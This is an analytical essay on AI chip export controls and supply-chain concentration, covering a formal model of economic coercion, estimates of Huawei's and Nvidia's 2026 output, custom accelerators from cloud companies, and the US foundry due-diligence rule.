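More competition among American chip designers would not help a buyer that the US government bars from buying their chips. Such a buyer can smuggle chips, make do with fewer or fund a supplier of its own. A third group of analysts expects it to fund a supplier, so each use of a chokepoint helps to weaken it. Huang made this argument about China in 2025, when his company had chips to sell there. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* reaches a similar conclusion from outside the industry. It recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, but not their best, so that Chinese companies have less to gain from speeding up their own designs. Its larger concern is that if American chips were only slightly better than Huawei's, the many Huawei devices already in use abroad would give other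 countries a reason to build their AI systems entirely on Huawei hardware.

### How a threat turns into power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, state the argument most precisely. They model a dominant country, the hegemon, that controls an input foreign firms need. Their main example is financial services, because most international payments depend on systems that the United States can close to a bank or a country. The general model covers any input.

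The model runs in three stages. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms and cannot change them later. Second, the hegemon demands something from foreign firms, such as money, a change in what they buy or a political concession, and threatens to cut off any that refuse. Third, firms produce and trade on the terms they have accepted.

A firm gives in only if complying costs it no more than exclusion would. Clayton and colleagues call this the participation constraint:

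V − T ≥ V°

V is what the firm earns if it keeps the hegemon's inputs and meets any conditions on its purchases, and T is the payment the hegemon demands. V° is what the firm earns if it refuses and loses those inputs. A firm that earns 100 with access and 40 without will pay up to 60 to keep it. The hegemon makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it demands the full 60, and the firm ends up with 40 whether it agrees or not.

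Power is the size of the gap before the hegemon demands anything. Clayton and colleagues measure it as ln V − ln V°, which turns it into a proportional loss: a power of 0.10 means that cutting the firm off would cost it about 10 per cent of its profit. To calculate it they assume a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that buyers are equally willing to swap one version of a good for another at every price. In their simplified version, each input then contributes:

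power = [β/(1 − β)] × Ω × [1/(1 − ς)] × ln[1 − F + F × (1 − ω)ᵏ], where k = (ς − 1)/(σ − 1)

- ω is the hegemon's share of the country's spending on foreign versions of the input.
- F is the foreign share of all the country's spending on that input.
- Ω is the input's share of total spending on inputs.
- σ measures how easily buyers swap one foreign version for another.
- ς measures how easily they swap foreign versions for home ones.
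- β describes returns to scale. The authors set it at 0.8, which makes the first factor 4.

If the country makes no version of its own, F is 1 and the formula shrinks to:

power = [β/(1 − β)] × [Ω/(σ − 1)] × ln[1/(1 − ω)]

The table applies this shorter formula to an input that accounts for 10 per cent of spending, a figure invented for the example. The two values of σ come from the paper, which uses 1.78 for financial services, where buyers find it hard to switch, and 6 for everything else.

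| Hegemon's share of foreign supply | Power, easy switching (σ = 6) | Profit lost | Power, hard switching (σ = 1.78) | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 21% | 1.54 | 78% |
| 85% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.97 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.36 | 30% |

A hegemon's power grows without limit as its share approaches 100 per cent. If its share falls from 95 to 85 per cent, it loses 37 per cent of its power, whatever the value of σ. That is nearly as much power as it would lose if its share then fell from 85 to 50 per cent.

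*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a plainer account by the same authors, makes the drop sound bigger by saying that a hegemon's leverage "dissipates rapidly" at 85 per cent. By their formula, the hegemon still has nearly two-thirds of the power it had at 95 per cent, and where switching is hard it can still wipe out most of a firm's profit.

Their real-world example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after seizing Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

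For AI accelerators in China, the hegemon's share of foreign supply is already close to 100 per cent, because the main foreign sellers are American, but the home share can change. If the foreign supply disappears altogether and home-made chips are a reasonable substitute (ς above 1), the last two factors of the longer formula become ln[1/(1 − F)]/(ς − 1), where 1 − F is the home share of spending before the cut-off. Raising that share from 5 to 15 per cent cuts the loss by the same 37 per cent. A government can therefore substantially reduce the loss from a ban with a mediocre home chip that some of its companies already use.

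### Why governments pay for inferior home versions

In the model, the hegemon takes the whole gap between V and V°, so a country's firms never keep the benefit of better access. Their government can help them only by raising V°, which is what they would earn without that access. If a home supplier raises a firm's V° from 40 to 70, the most the hegemon can demand falls from 60 to 30, even though the firm would still prefer the foreign version.

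Economies of scale push governments further. A domestic payment system, or a domestic chip with its own software, improves as more local firms use it, so each purchase of the foreign version reduces that improvement. The government therefore subsidises the domestic version and restricts the foreign one. In the basic model, its best policy is to shut the foreign version out completely. When every country does this, they all end up worse off than they would be with no hegemon. Clayton and colleagues describe full separation as an extreme case and expect only a tendency towards it in general.

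The hegemon can do better by committing to take only a small fixed fraction of what firms earn with access to its products. Other governments then have less reason to keep those products out, and both sides are better off than under full separation. Clayton and colleagues see the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as sets of rules through which a dominant country makes its restraint believable.

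For chips, this would mean selling on moderate terms that buyers expect to last. The Brookings proposal comes close, but Washington would struggle to convince anyone that the terms would last after its reversals over the H20 and H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent US policy as "inconsistent and mercurial", and Congress has been pushing to tighten the rules that the president loosened.

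### Chip controls mostly deny instead of threatening

In the model, the hegemon never has to carry out its threat because firms comply. With chip controls, the US government has mostly cut off access instead of only threatening to. Since October 2022 it has barred the sale of US companies' most powerful AI chips to China, and China cannot regain full access through any payment or concession. The H20 and H200 licences, which give the US government a share of the proceeds, are closer to the model, but they exclude the best chips.

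If the hegemon demands nothing, it gains nothing from the target's compliance. The United States gains from the shortage itself, so the natural measure of the control's effect is the computing power China would have had without the control, minus whatever it manages to make, rent or smuggle instead.

An outright export ban also changes the argument about home suppliers, in two opposite ways. In the model, a government that wants to build a home industry has to keep the foreign product out itself and overrule firms that prefer it. An export ban does both for it. If the US government stops Nvidia from selling to Alibaba, Alibaba has to try Huawei.

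But denial can also hurt the home supplier. In the basic model, the home version needs only local inputs, so the hegemon can't block its production. Huawei's accelerators depend on fabrication machines and memory that came mostly from abroad until recently, and the US and its allies restrict those too.

Clayton and colleagues assume that after a cut-off, firms can rearrange their purchases but nobody can build a new industry in the time available. Their results therefore concern preparation before a threat, whereas China has had several years to build since its own cut-off began.

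### What China's chip chain could make in 2026

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of Huawei's output, based on how much memory the company could get. Its central figure for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend accelerators.

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
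| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which would put Huawei's output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or up to 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's error range.

These estimates are rough. The 90 per cent intervals in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of the main chip designers, typically span a factor of two, and its smuggling figure for Huawei is based on unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. Estimates for 2025 differed even more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, collected figures from 200,000 chips, the US Commerce Department's number, to 400,000. It added a deliberately aggressive scenario of 800,000,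 which is the same as Epoch AI's later central estimate for 2025.

Forecasts that Huawei would make very few chips were probably too low by a factor of two or more, but the comparison with Nvidia hardly changes. Even in McGuire's aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, it reaches only 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024, and Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before US controls on that memory took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About two-thirds of the chips in its estimate for that year could run on Chinese memory, a large shift in a short time, but three-quarters of those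 would use the slower kind.

The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own-brand HBM without naming the manufacturer.

**Fabrication.** SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for such advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month, so it expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. Other Chinese chip designers may still struggle to get enough capacity. TrendForce's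 *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) doubted that Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, could triple its output in 2026 as it reportedly planned, because too many designers wanted the same SMIC lines.

The lines are also slow and wasteful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer.

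Yield depends heavily on chip size, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work on the same line. By the same arithmetic, a 665-square-millimetre die, roughly the size in the 910C, would yield 18 per cent, and a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in the 950, would yield 35 per cent. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chips have less total processing power than its 2025 model, which McGuire read as a sign of trouble. Huawei seems to have accepted weaker chips so that SMIC could make more of them.

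Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the performance gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5-fold in 2027.

The gap in value for money is smaller. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs about $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei is therefore closer to Nvidia than the gap in arithmetic suggests on tasks limited by memory bandwidth, which include much of the work of running a trained model. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its planned SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though data travelling between distant chips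 in the SuperPoD has to share slower connections.

**Software.** When DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, the training run failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice.

The argument that controls create rivals fits software best. CUDA became strong partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults that Nvidia then fixed. Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips now find faults in CANN, Huawei's equivalent, for Huawei to fix. This is the kind of scale effect that Clayton and colleagues describe. Epoch AI thinks it could improve the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

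### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips faster than those chips have caught up with foreign ones. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate China's AI server market. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Huawei's head, Eric Xu, that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Xu relied on Huawei's own data, and the company has an interest in making the claim, but it is plausible because the US and Chinese governments are both holding down Nvidia's sales.

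By mid-2026, Beijing was limiting Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than Washington was. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if each stated how many it wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, about a fifth of what the US rule would have allowed, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

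James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company must keep most of its allowance under its US licence, which he understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Companies could thus use Nvidia's computing power abroad while most of the home market stayed open for Chinese chips.

McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win approval for a better chip. Washington did then approve the H200, which fits his reading, but bargaining alone doesn't explain why Beijing rationed that chip too. Another possible reason, based on the model, is that a government may accept less computing power now to build up a domestic supplier that protects it later. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping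 self-sufficiency as its aim.

Chinese AI developers still want Nvidia's chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Many also rent these chips abroad. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, shortly before a US rule on remote access took effect. Nvidia would have little need for this threshold if Huawei were meeting Chinese demand.

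### How much did the controls cause?

China was trying to develop its own chips before the US controls of October 2022. The central government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. The US had also imposed earlier controls, restricting Huawei in 2019 and cutting it off from TSMC in 2020. Comparing China before and after 2022 therefore can't isolate the effect of the controls.

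The most direct evidence comes from Clayton and colleagues, who used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. They found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by increasing domestic research and development. This supports the claim that controls stimulate effort, but it relies on what companies and analysts said, and Chinese companies have good reason to tell investors and officials that they are replacing foreign technology. Research spending is also a poor measure of how many working chips result.

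Chatham House describes DeepSeek's cheap, efficient models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised US officials, as market responses to the controls. DeepSeek is weak evidence that the controls are creating a new chip industry, because developers with plenty of chips also look for more efficient methods, and needing fewer chips is not the same as making them. DeepSeek does support Chatham House's broader point that hardware is becoming a less reliable chokepoint as algorithms improve.

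Controls have also steered Chinese research towards technologies they don't cover. Because SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export rules don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Huawei doesn't expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic before 2030, while Nvidia plans a stacked-logic chip for 2028 on a much denser process.

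The argument usually lumps together two kinds of control. A ban on selling finished accelerators to China raises demand for Huawei's chips, while a ban on selling Huawei the means of making them, such as TSMC's services, HBM and lithography machines, reduces its supply. Without either ban, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC and buying Korean memory, so its chips would probably be better, but far more Chinese buyers would have chosen Nvidia. Together, the bans have given Huawei a bigger share of its home market but less computing power to sell there. Huawei built the 910C, its best chip of 2025, largely from parts that the controls were meant to deny it, which shows how much the limits on supply mattered.

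### Denied equipment and memory still cap China's output

Defenders of the controls can make their case even if China keeps trying to compete. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls are worth keeping even though they can at best slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC. McGuire goes further and treats Huawei's position as proof that the controls work.

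Epoch AI's projections support the controls for the rest of the decade. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply would raise that to about 11 per cent, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. China's memory shortage should ease considerably, as Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then each Nvidia chip will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as a Huawei chip, up from nearly three times. The limit would then increasingly be SMIC's lack of advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce until after 2030.

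For the Brookings alternative to weaken the incentive to buy Huawei's chips, American companies would have to sell China enough to make them unnecessary, which means supplying much of the computing power that the controls exist to deny. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The policy might not have achieved its aim, since Beijing capped purchases at a small fraction of that number once Washington allowed them. The biggest problem with selling to China as a way of holding Huawei back is that, although it might have worked in 2018, by 2026 the Chinese government no longer trusted the supply enough to let its companies depend on it.

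Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's matters if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but a government that wants to count or limit chips needs to look at absolute numbers. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would fill eight clusters of 100,000, the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia made in 2026. A Chinese supply chain far too small to compete with Nvidia can therefore still make a worldwide chip count unreliable, unless Beijing lets inspectors into SMIC.

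## Cloud companies' own chips and the factories they share

Outside China, more and more companies design AI accelerators, but nearly all of them have TSMC make the chips. These companies include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). People who hold the fourth view conclude that the number of designers matters little as long as they all depend on one foundry, three memory makers and one company's packaging lines.

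An accelerator needs processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), HBM and a place on a packaging line. A year's output therefore can't exceed whichever runs out first:

accelerators ≤ min(dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

The formula doesn't include the number of designers. While supplies are short, a new designer mostly gets chips that another designer would have had. 蕃新聞's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (July 2026) reported that analysts had cut their estimate of Google's TPU output for the year from about 4 million to 3 million because TSMC couldn't package enough of them.

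Sources disagree about which input was scarcest in 2026. Tom's Hardware thought packaging was in shorter supply than fabrication, while Epoch AI expected memory to be the bottleneck through 2027. The fourth view holds in either case, because TSMC and the three memory makers supply all of the companies.

The formula matters less over several years, because more designers bring more money for expanding production. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines inside them. More designers may therefore eventually lead to more accelerators, though the same suppliers would still own the new factories.

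### How Epoch AI estimates the use of each input

The evidence that accelerators use a large share of packaging and memory capacity comes mainly from Epoch AI. It estimates how many of each model Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold in 2025 and adds Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock. It then uses each model's die size, memory and manufacturing losses to calculate the wafers, HBM and packaging that those chips needed.

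Epoch AI then divides by world supply, allowing for manufacturing time. TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. For the 2025 chips, the relevant supply was 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and about $31.6 billion of HBM. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and reports the median.

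This is the source of the contrast described earlier, in which the four designers used nearly all the packaging and HBM but only about an eighth of the advanced logic. Epoch AI's separate May 2026 update gives a lower packaging share, 80–85 per cent, after TSMC expanded its lines. The contrast is much the same with either figure.

HBM's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. A 10 per cent rise in its price would therefore add 6 or 7 per cent to the cost of those components, so the memory makers can hurt designers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply.

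### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Few chip designers publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from AI computing hardware by estimated chip prices. For Google, it starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, because Broadcom supplies the TPUs, and estimates how much of it comes from Google. It then divides that amount by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

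Epoch AI converts different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them together. It divides the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million Ironwood chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

On this measure, Nvidia's share of all capacity shipped since 2022 fell from 100 per cent at the start of that year to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, with Google second at about 18 per cent. The starting figure exaggerates the fall because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, although Google was making TPUs long before 2023.

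Shipments in a single quarter give a cleaner comparison. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists them for the last quarter of 2025, using the same H100-equivalent measure:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These shares give an HHI of about 4,800, roughly that of a market split between two equal-sized firms. Akimitsu's figures for accelerator design gave at least 7,400. Both scores are far above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but Nvidia's position looks considerably weaker on the newer figures.

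Google's shipments have since grown very quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about two million H100s. That is twice the computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments and about twice Google's total for the last quarter of 2025. But the whole market's quarterly shipments double about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so Google's share in the third quarter was probably still a little over a fifth.

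Epoch AI revises these estimates as it learns more. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 per cent, and in March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Its Nvidia estimates are firmer. Its model estimated that 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025, about 15 per cent below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

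Counting peak operations may also understate Google's share. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs sustain about 90 per cent of their peak on transformers, the design behind most language models, compared with 70–80 per cent for GPUs.

### Why other sources give Nvidia 80 or 90 per cent

Most of the disagreement about Nvidia's share is over which chips to count. The OECD figure of over 80 per cent covers only GPUs, which excludes TPUs and Trainium. A market study that counts only chips sold to outside customers also leaves out most TPUs and Trainium chips, because Google and Amazon have mainly used them themselves. Removing Google and Amazon from the table above raises Nvidia's share from 65.5 to 89 per cent.

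Ranking companies by revenue also favours Nvidia, because Nvidia earns a higher margin. The price of a chip is its production cost divided by one minus the gross margin. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's margin at around 75 per cent and Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50–65 per cent. If two chips each cost $6,000 to make, Nvidia would charge $24,000 for one and Broadcom would charge between $12,000 and about $17,000 for the other. The Nvidia chip would then count for 1.4 to 2 times as much, even if both did the same work.

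The best measure depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how much computing power could fall outside a rule designed for Nvidia needs the share of capacity. Revenue and profit are better measures of how much Nvidia can spend on lobbying or on reserving TSMC's production lines.

### How a cloud company gets its own chip

A custom chip usually involves three companies. Google, for example, decides the overall architecture of its TPU. Broadcom turns that into a physical layout, places the orders with TSMC and oversees production. TSMC makes the processor dies and packages them with HBM, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli design company it bought in 2015, with outside help from the design firms Marvell and Alchip.

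The main designs pass through very few hands:

| Company | Chip | Design partner | Foundry | Score under US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood (TPU v7) | Broadcom, MediaTek | TSMC | 36,900 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Marvell, Alchip (Trainium line) | TSMC | 20,100 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Marvell | TSMC | 40,000 |
| Meta | MTIA 400 | Broadcom | TSMC | at least 48,000 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeno | Broadcom | TSMC | – |
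| Tesla | AI6 | – | Samsung | – |

Broadcom and Marvell hold about 95 per cent of this co-design business, according to Tom's Hardware. The growth in custom chips has therefore created another concentrated layer, which most descriptions of the stack leave out. Google has begun to spread its orders by bringing in the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. The move could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 per cent, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. But MediaTek also gets its packaging from TSMC. It reportedly booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers at first and might need 150,000 by 2027.

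Counting chip designers also overstates the number of real alternatives to Nvidia. Microsoft's first accelerator, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, and its successor arrived about six months late. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip in August 2025. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips but agreed in February 2026 to buy millions from Nvidia.

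Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's 2026 allocation of CoWoS packaging capacity at about 60 per cent, or 595,000 wafers, compared with 15 per cent for Broadcom and 11 per cent for AMD. Broadcom has to divide its share among Google and several other customers.

### Google starts selling TPUs

Until the second quarter of 2026, companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google then began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, who expected to record the "vast majority" of revenue from the existing agreements in 2027.

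Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the main buyer. It committed to more than a million TPUs in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it would buy about 400,000 and rent the other 600,000. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects Anthropic to become the company's largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of a newer TPU in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026) describes a third route to customers, a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

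Google doesn't sell chips the way Nvidia does. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said computing power goes first to research on artificial general intelligence, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers, as 蕃新聞 reported. Ashkenazi said demand exceeded Google's supply, so Google would rent more computing power from others.

The change weakens one of the fourth view's assumptions. When Google kept every TPU, officials could ask Google where they were. Once customers install TPUs in their own buildings, Google becomes a seller that may need export licences and, like Nvidia, gains a commercial interest in looser rules.

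### OpenAI's chip, and who might own a factory

OpenAI took the same three-company route in October 2025, when it agreed with Broadcom to develop 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. Broadcom had started shipping the first, Jalapeno, by September 2026 and expected OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. Tan says Jalapeno runs trained models better than Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, at half the cost of a GPU. Broadcom sells the chip and tuned it for OpenAI's models, so his comparison is weak evidence of how well it would suit anyone else.

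Tan also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centres, which would integrate them further downstream, towards hosting. Integrating upstream into fabrication is much harder. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company might have to build a giant chip factory itself, but he did not commit to building one. Tesla's AI6 chip relies on a $16.5 billion manufacturing contract with Samsung. That contract changes the supply chain more than Jalapeno does, because it moves an AI chip away from TSMC.

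### How export rules handle many designers

US export controls already deal fairly easily with a growing number of honest designers, because the thresholds apply to a chip's performance, whoever designed it. The scores in the table above, calculated from 8-bit operations, are all at least four times the threshold of 4,800. Regulators don't need a new rule when a cloud company launches a new accelerator, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government apply the existing one to chips made by TSMC.

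Dishonest designers are the bigger problem. A foundry sees the layout of a die, but it may not know what the customer will use it for, how many dies will go into one package or who is really paying. TSMC has hundreds of customers for its advanced lines, so a restricted order can go unnoticed among the others.

The case of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, exposed this weakness in 2024. That October, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, four years after the US cut Huawei off from the foundry. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies in January 2025. The TSMC wafers used for Huawei's later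 910C came from the same episode.

TSMC failed to recognise who one of its customers was, and as a result it made a large part of Huawei's best chips, which more cautious foundries might have refused to make. Because production was concentrated at TSMC, a single decision there was enough to stop it once the company understood what had happened.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule that shifts the burden of proof. Before it, a foundry could generally accept a customer's account of a chip unless something looked wrong. The rule now works roughly as follows:

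1. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip, meaning one made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better, must presume that it is a restricted data-centre accelerator.
2. The presumption lapses if the designer is "approved" or "authorised". The department publishes the approved list, which includes big established companies such as Nvidia and AMD.
3. For other designers, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
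4. A packaging company on a second approved list can give the same confirmation.
5. If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the chip as restricted and get a licence where the destination requires one.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Foundries must also report to the department on their sales to authorised designers.

The limit covers the whole package because designers can split a processor into pieces. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each would pass separately, but a package containing both would have 40 billion and exceed the limit. Microsoft's Maia 200, with more than 140 billion, is far over it. The rule would have made Sophgo's route much harder, because a Chinese designer could not use step 2 and would have needed a trusted packager to count the transistors.

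The rule stayed in force after the Trump administration withdrew the wider Biden-era chip controls in May 2025. Its transitional terms automatically authorised most designers based in Taiwan and allied countries until 13 April 2026. After that date, designers not yet on the approved list were supposed to apply to join it.

Such a rule is workable because few companies can make or package these chips, so the department can supervise them and let them screen thousands of designs. That is good evidence for the fourth view. However, the approved list lets established designers pass automatically, while a start-up has to apply or accept extra checks. The rule may therefore discourage start-ups from designing chips, even though it can work with many designers.

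### What would overturn the fourth view

A second leading foundry would weaken the view less than it might seem. If Samsung or Intel took a third of TSMC's accelerator business, officials would have more plants to watch, and chip designers would gain bargaining power against TSMC. But Washington would lose little of its own bargaining power, because South Korea is an American ally and Intel is an American company. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany are also in friendly countries.

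New capacity outside those countries would matter far more, and packaging is the easiest part to build there because it doesn't require EUV machines. Huawei produced finished accelerators such as the 910C after losing access to TSMC, so Chinese lines were presumably already packaging chips. Packaging may limit how many chips Nvidia and Google can make without being a chokepoint against China.

Scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits what a smuggler could do with dies obtained through hidden orders. Such orders would become much more dangerous if smugglers could get the memory and packaging they need. Diverting 1 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers, about 33,000 a year, would provide about a twelfth as much silicon as the four big American designers used in 2025. A smuggler could hide an order of that size among the phone and laptop chips made on the same lines.

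The fourth view already fails in China, which has a separate chain. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards supplied in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei made only about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips that year and, because its chips are weaker, 3 per cent of the computing capacity shipped in the last quarter. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

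## When an integrated chip firm gains by cutting off rivals

Google now sells accelerators to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. A company in Google's position could hurt a competitor by refusing to supply it, or by supplying it late, at a higher price or with worse support. Economists call this foreclosure and have debated since the 1970s when it is profitable.

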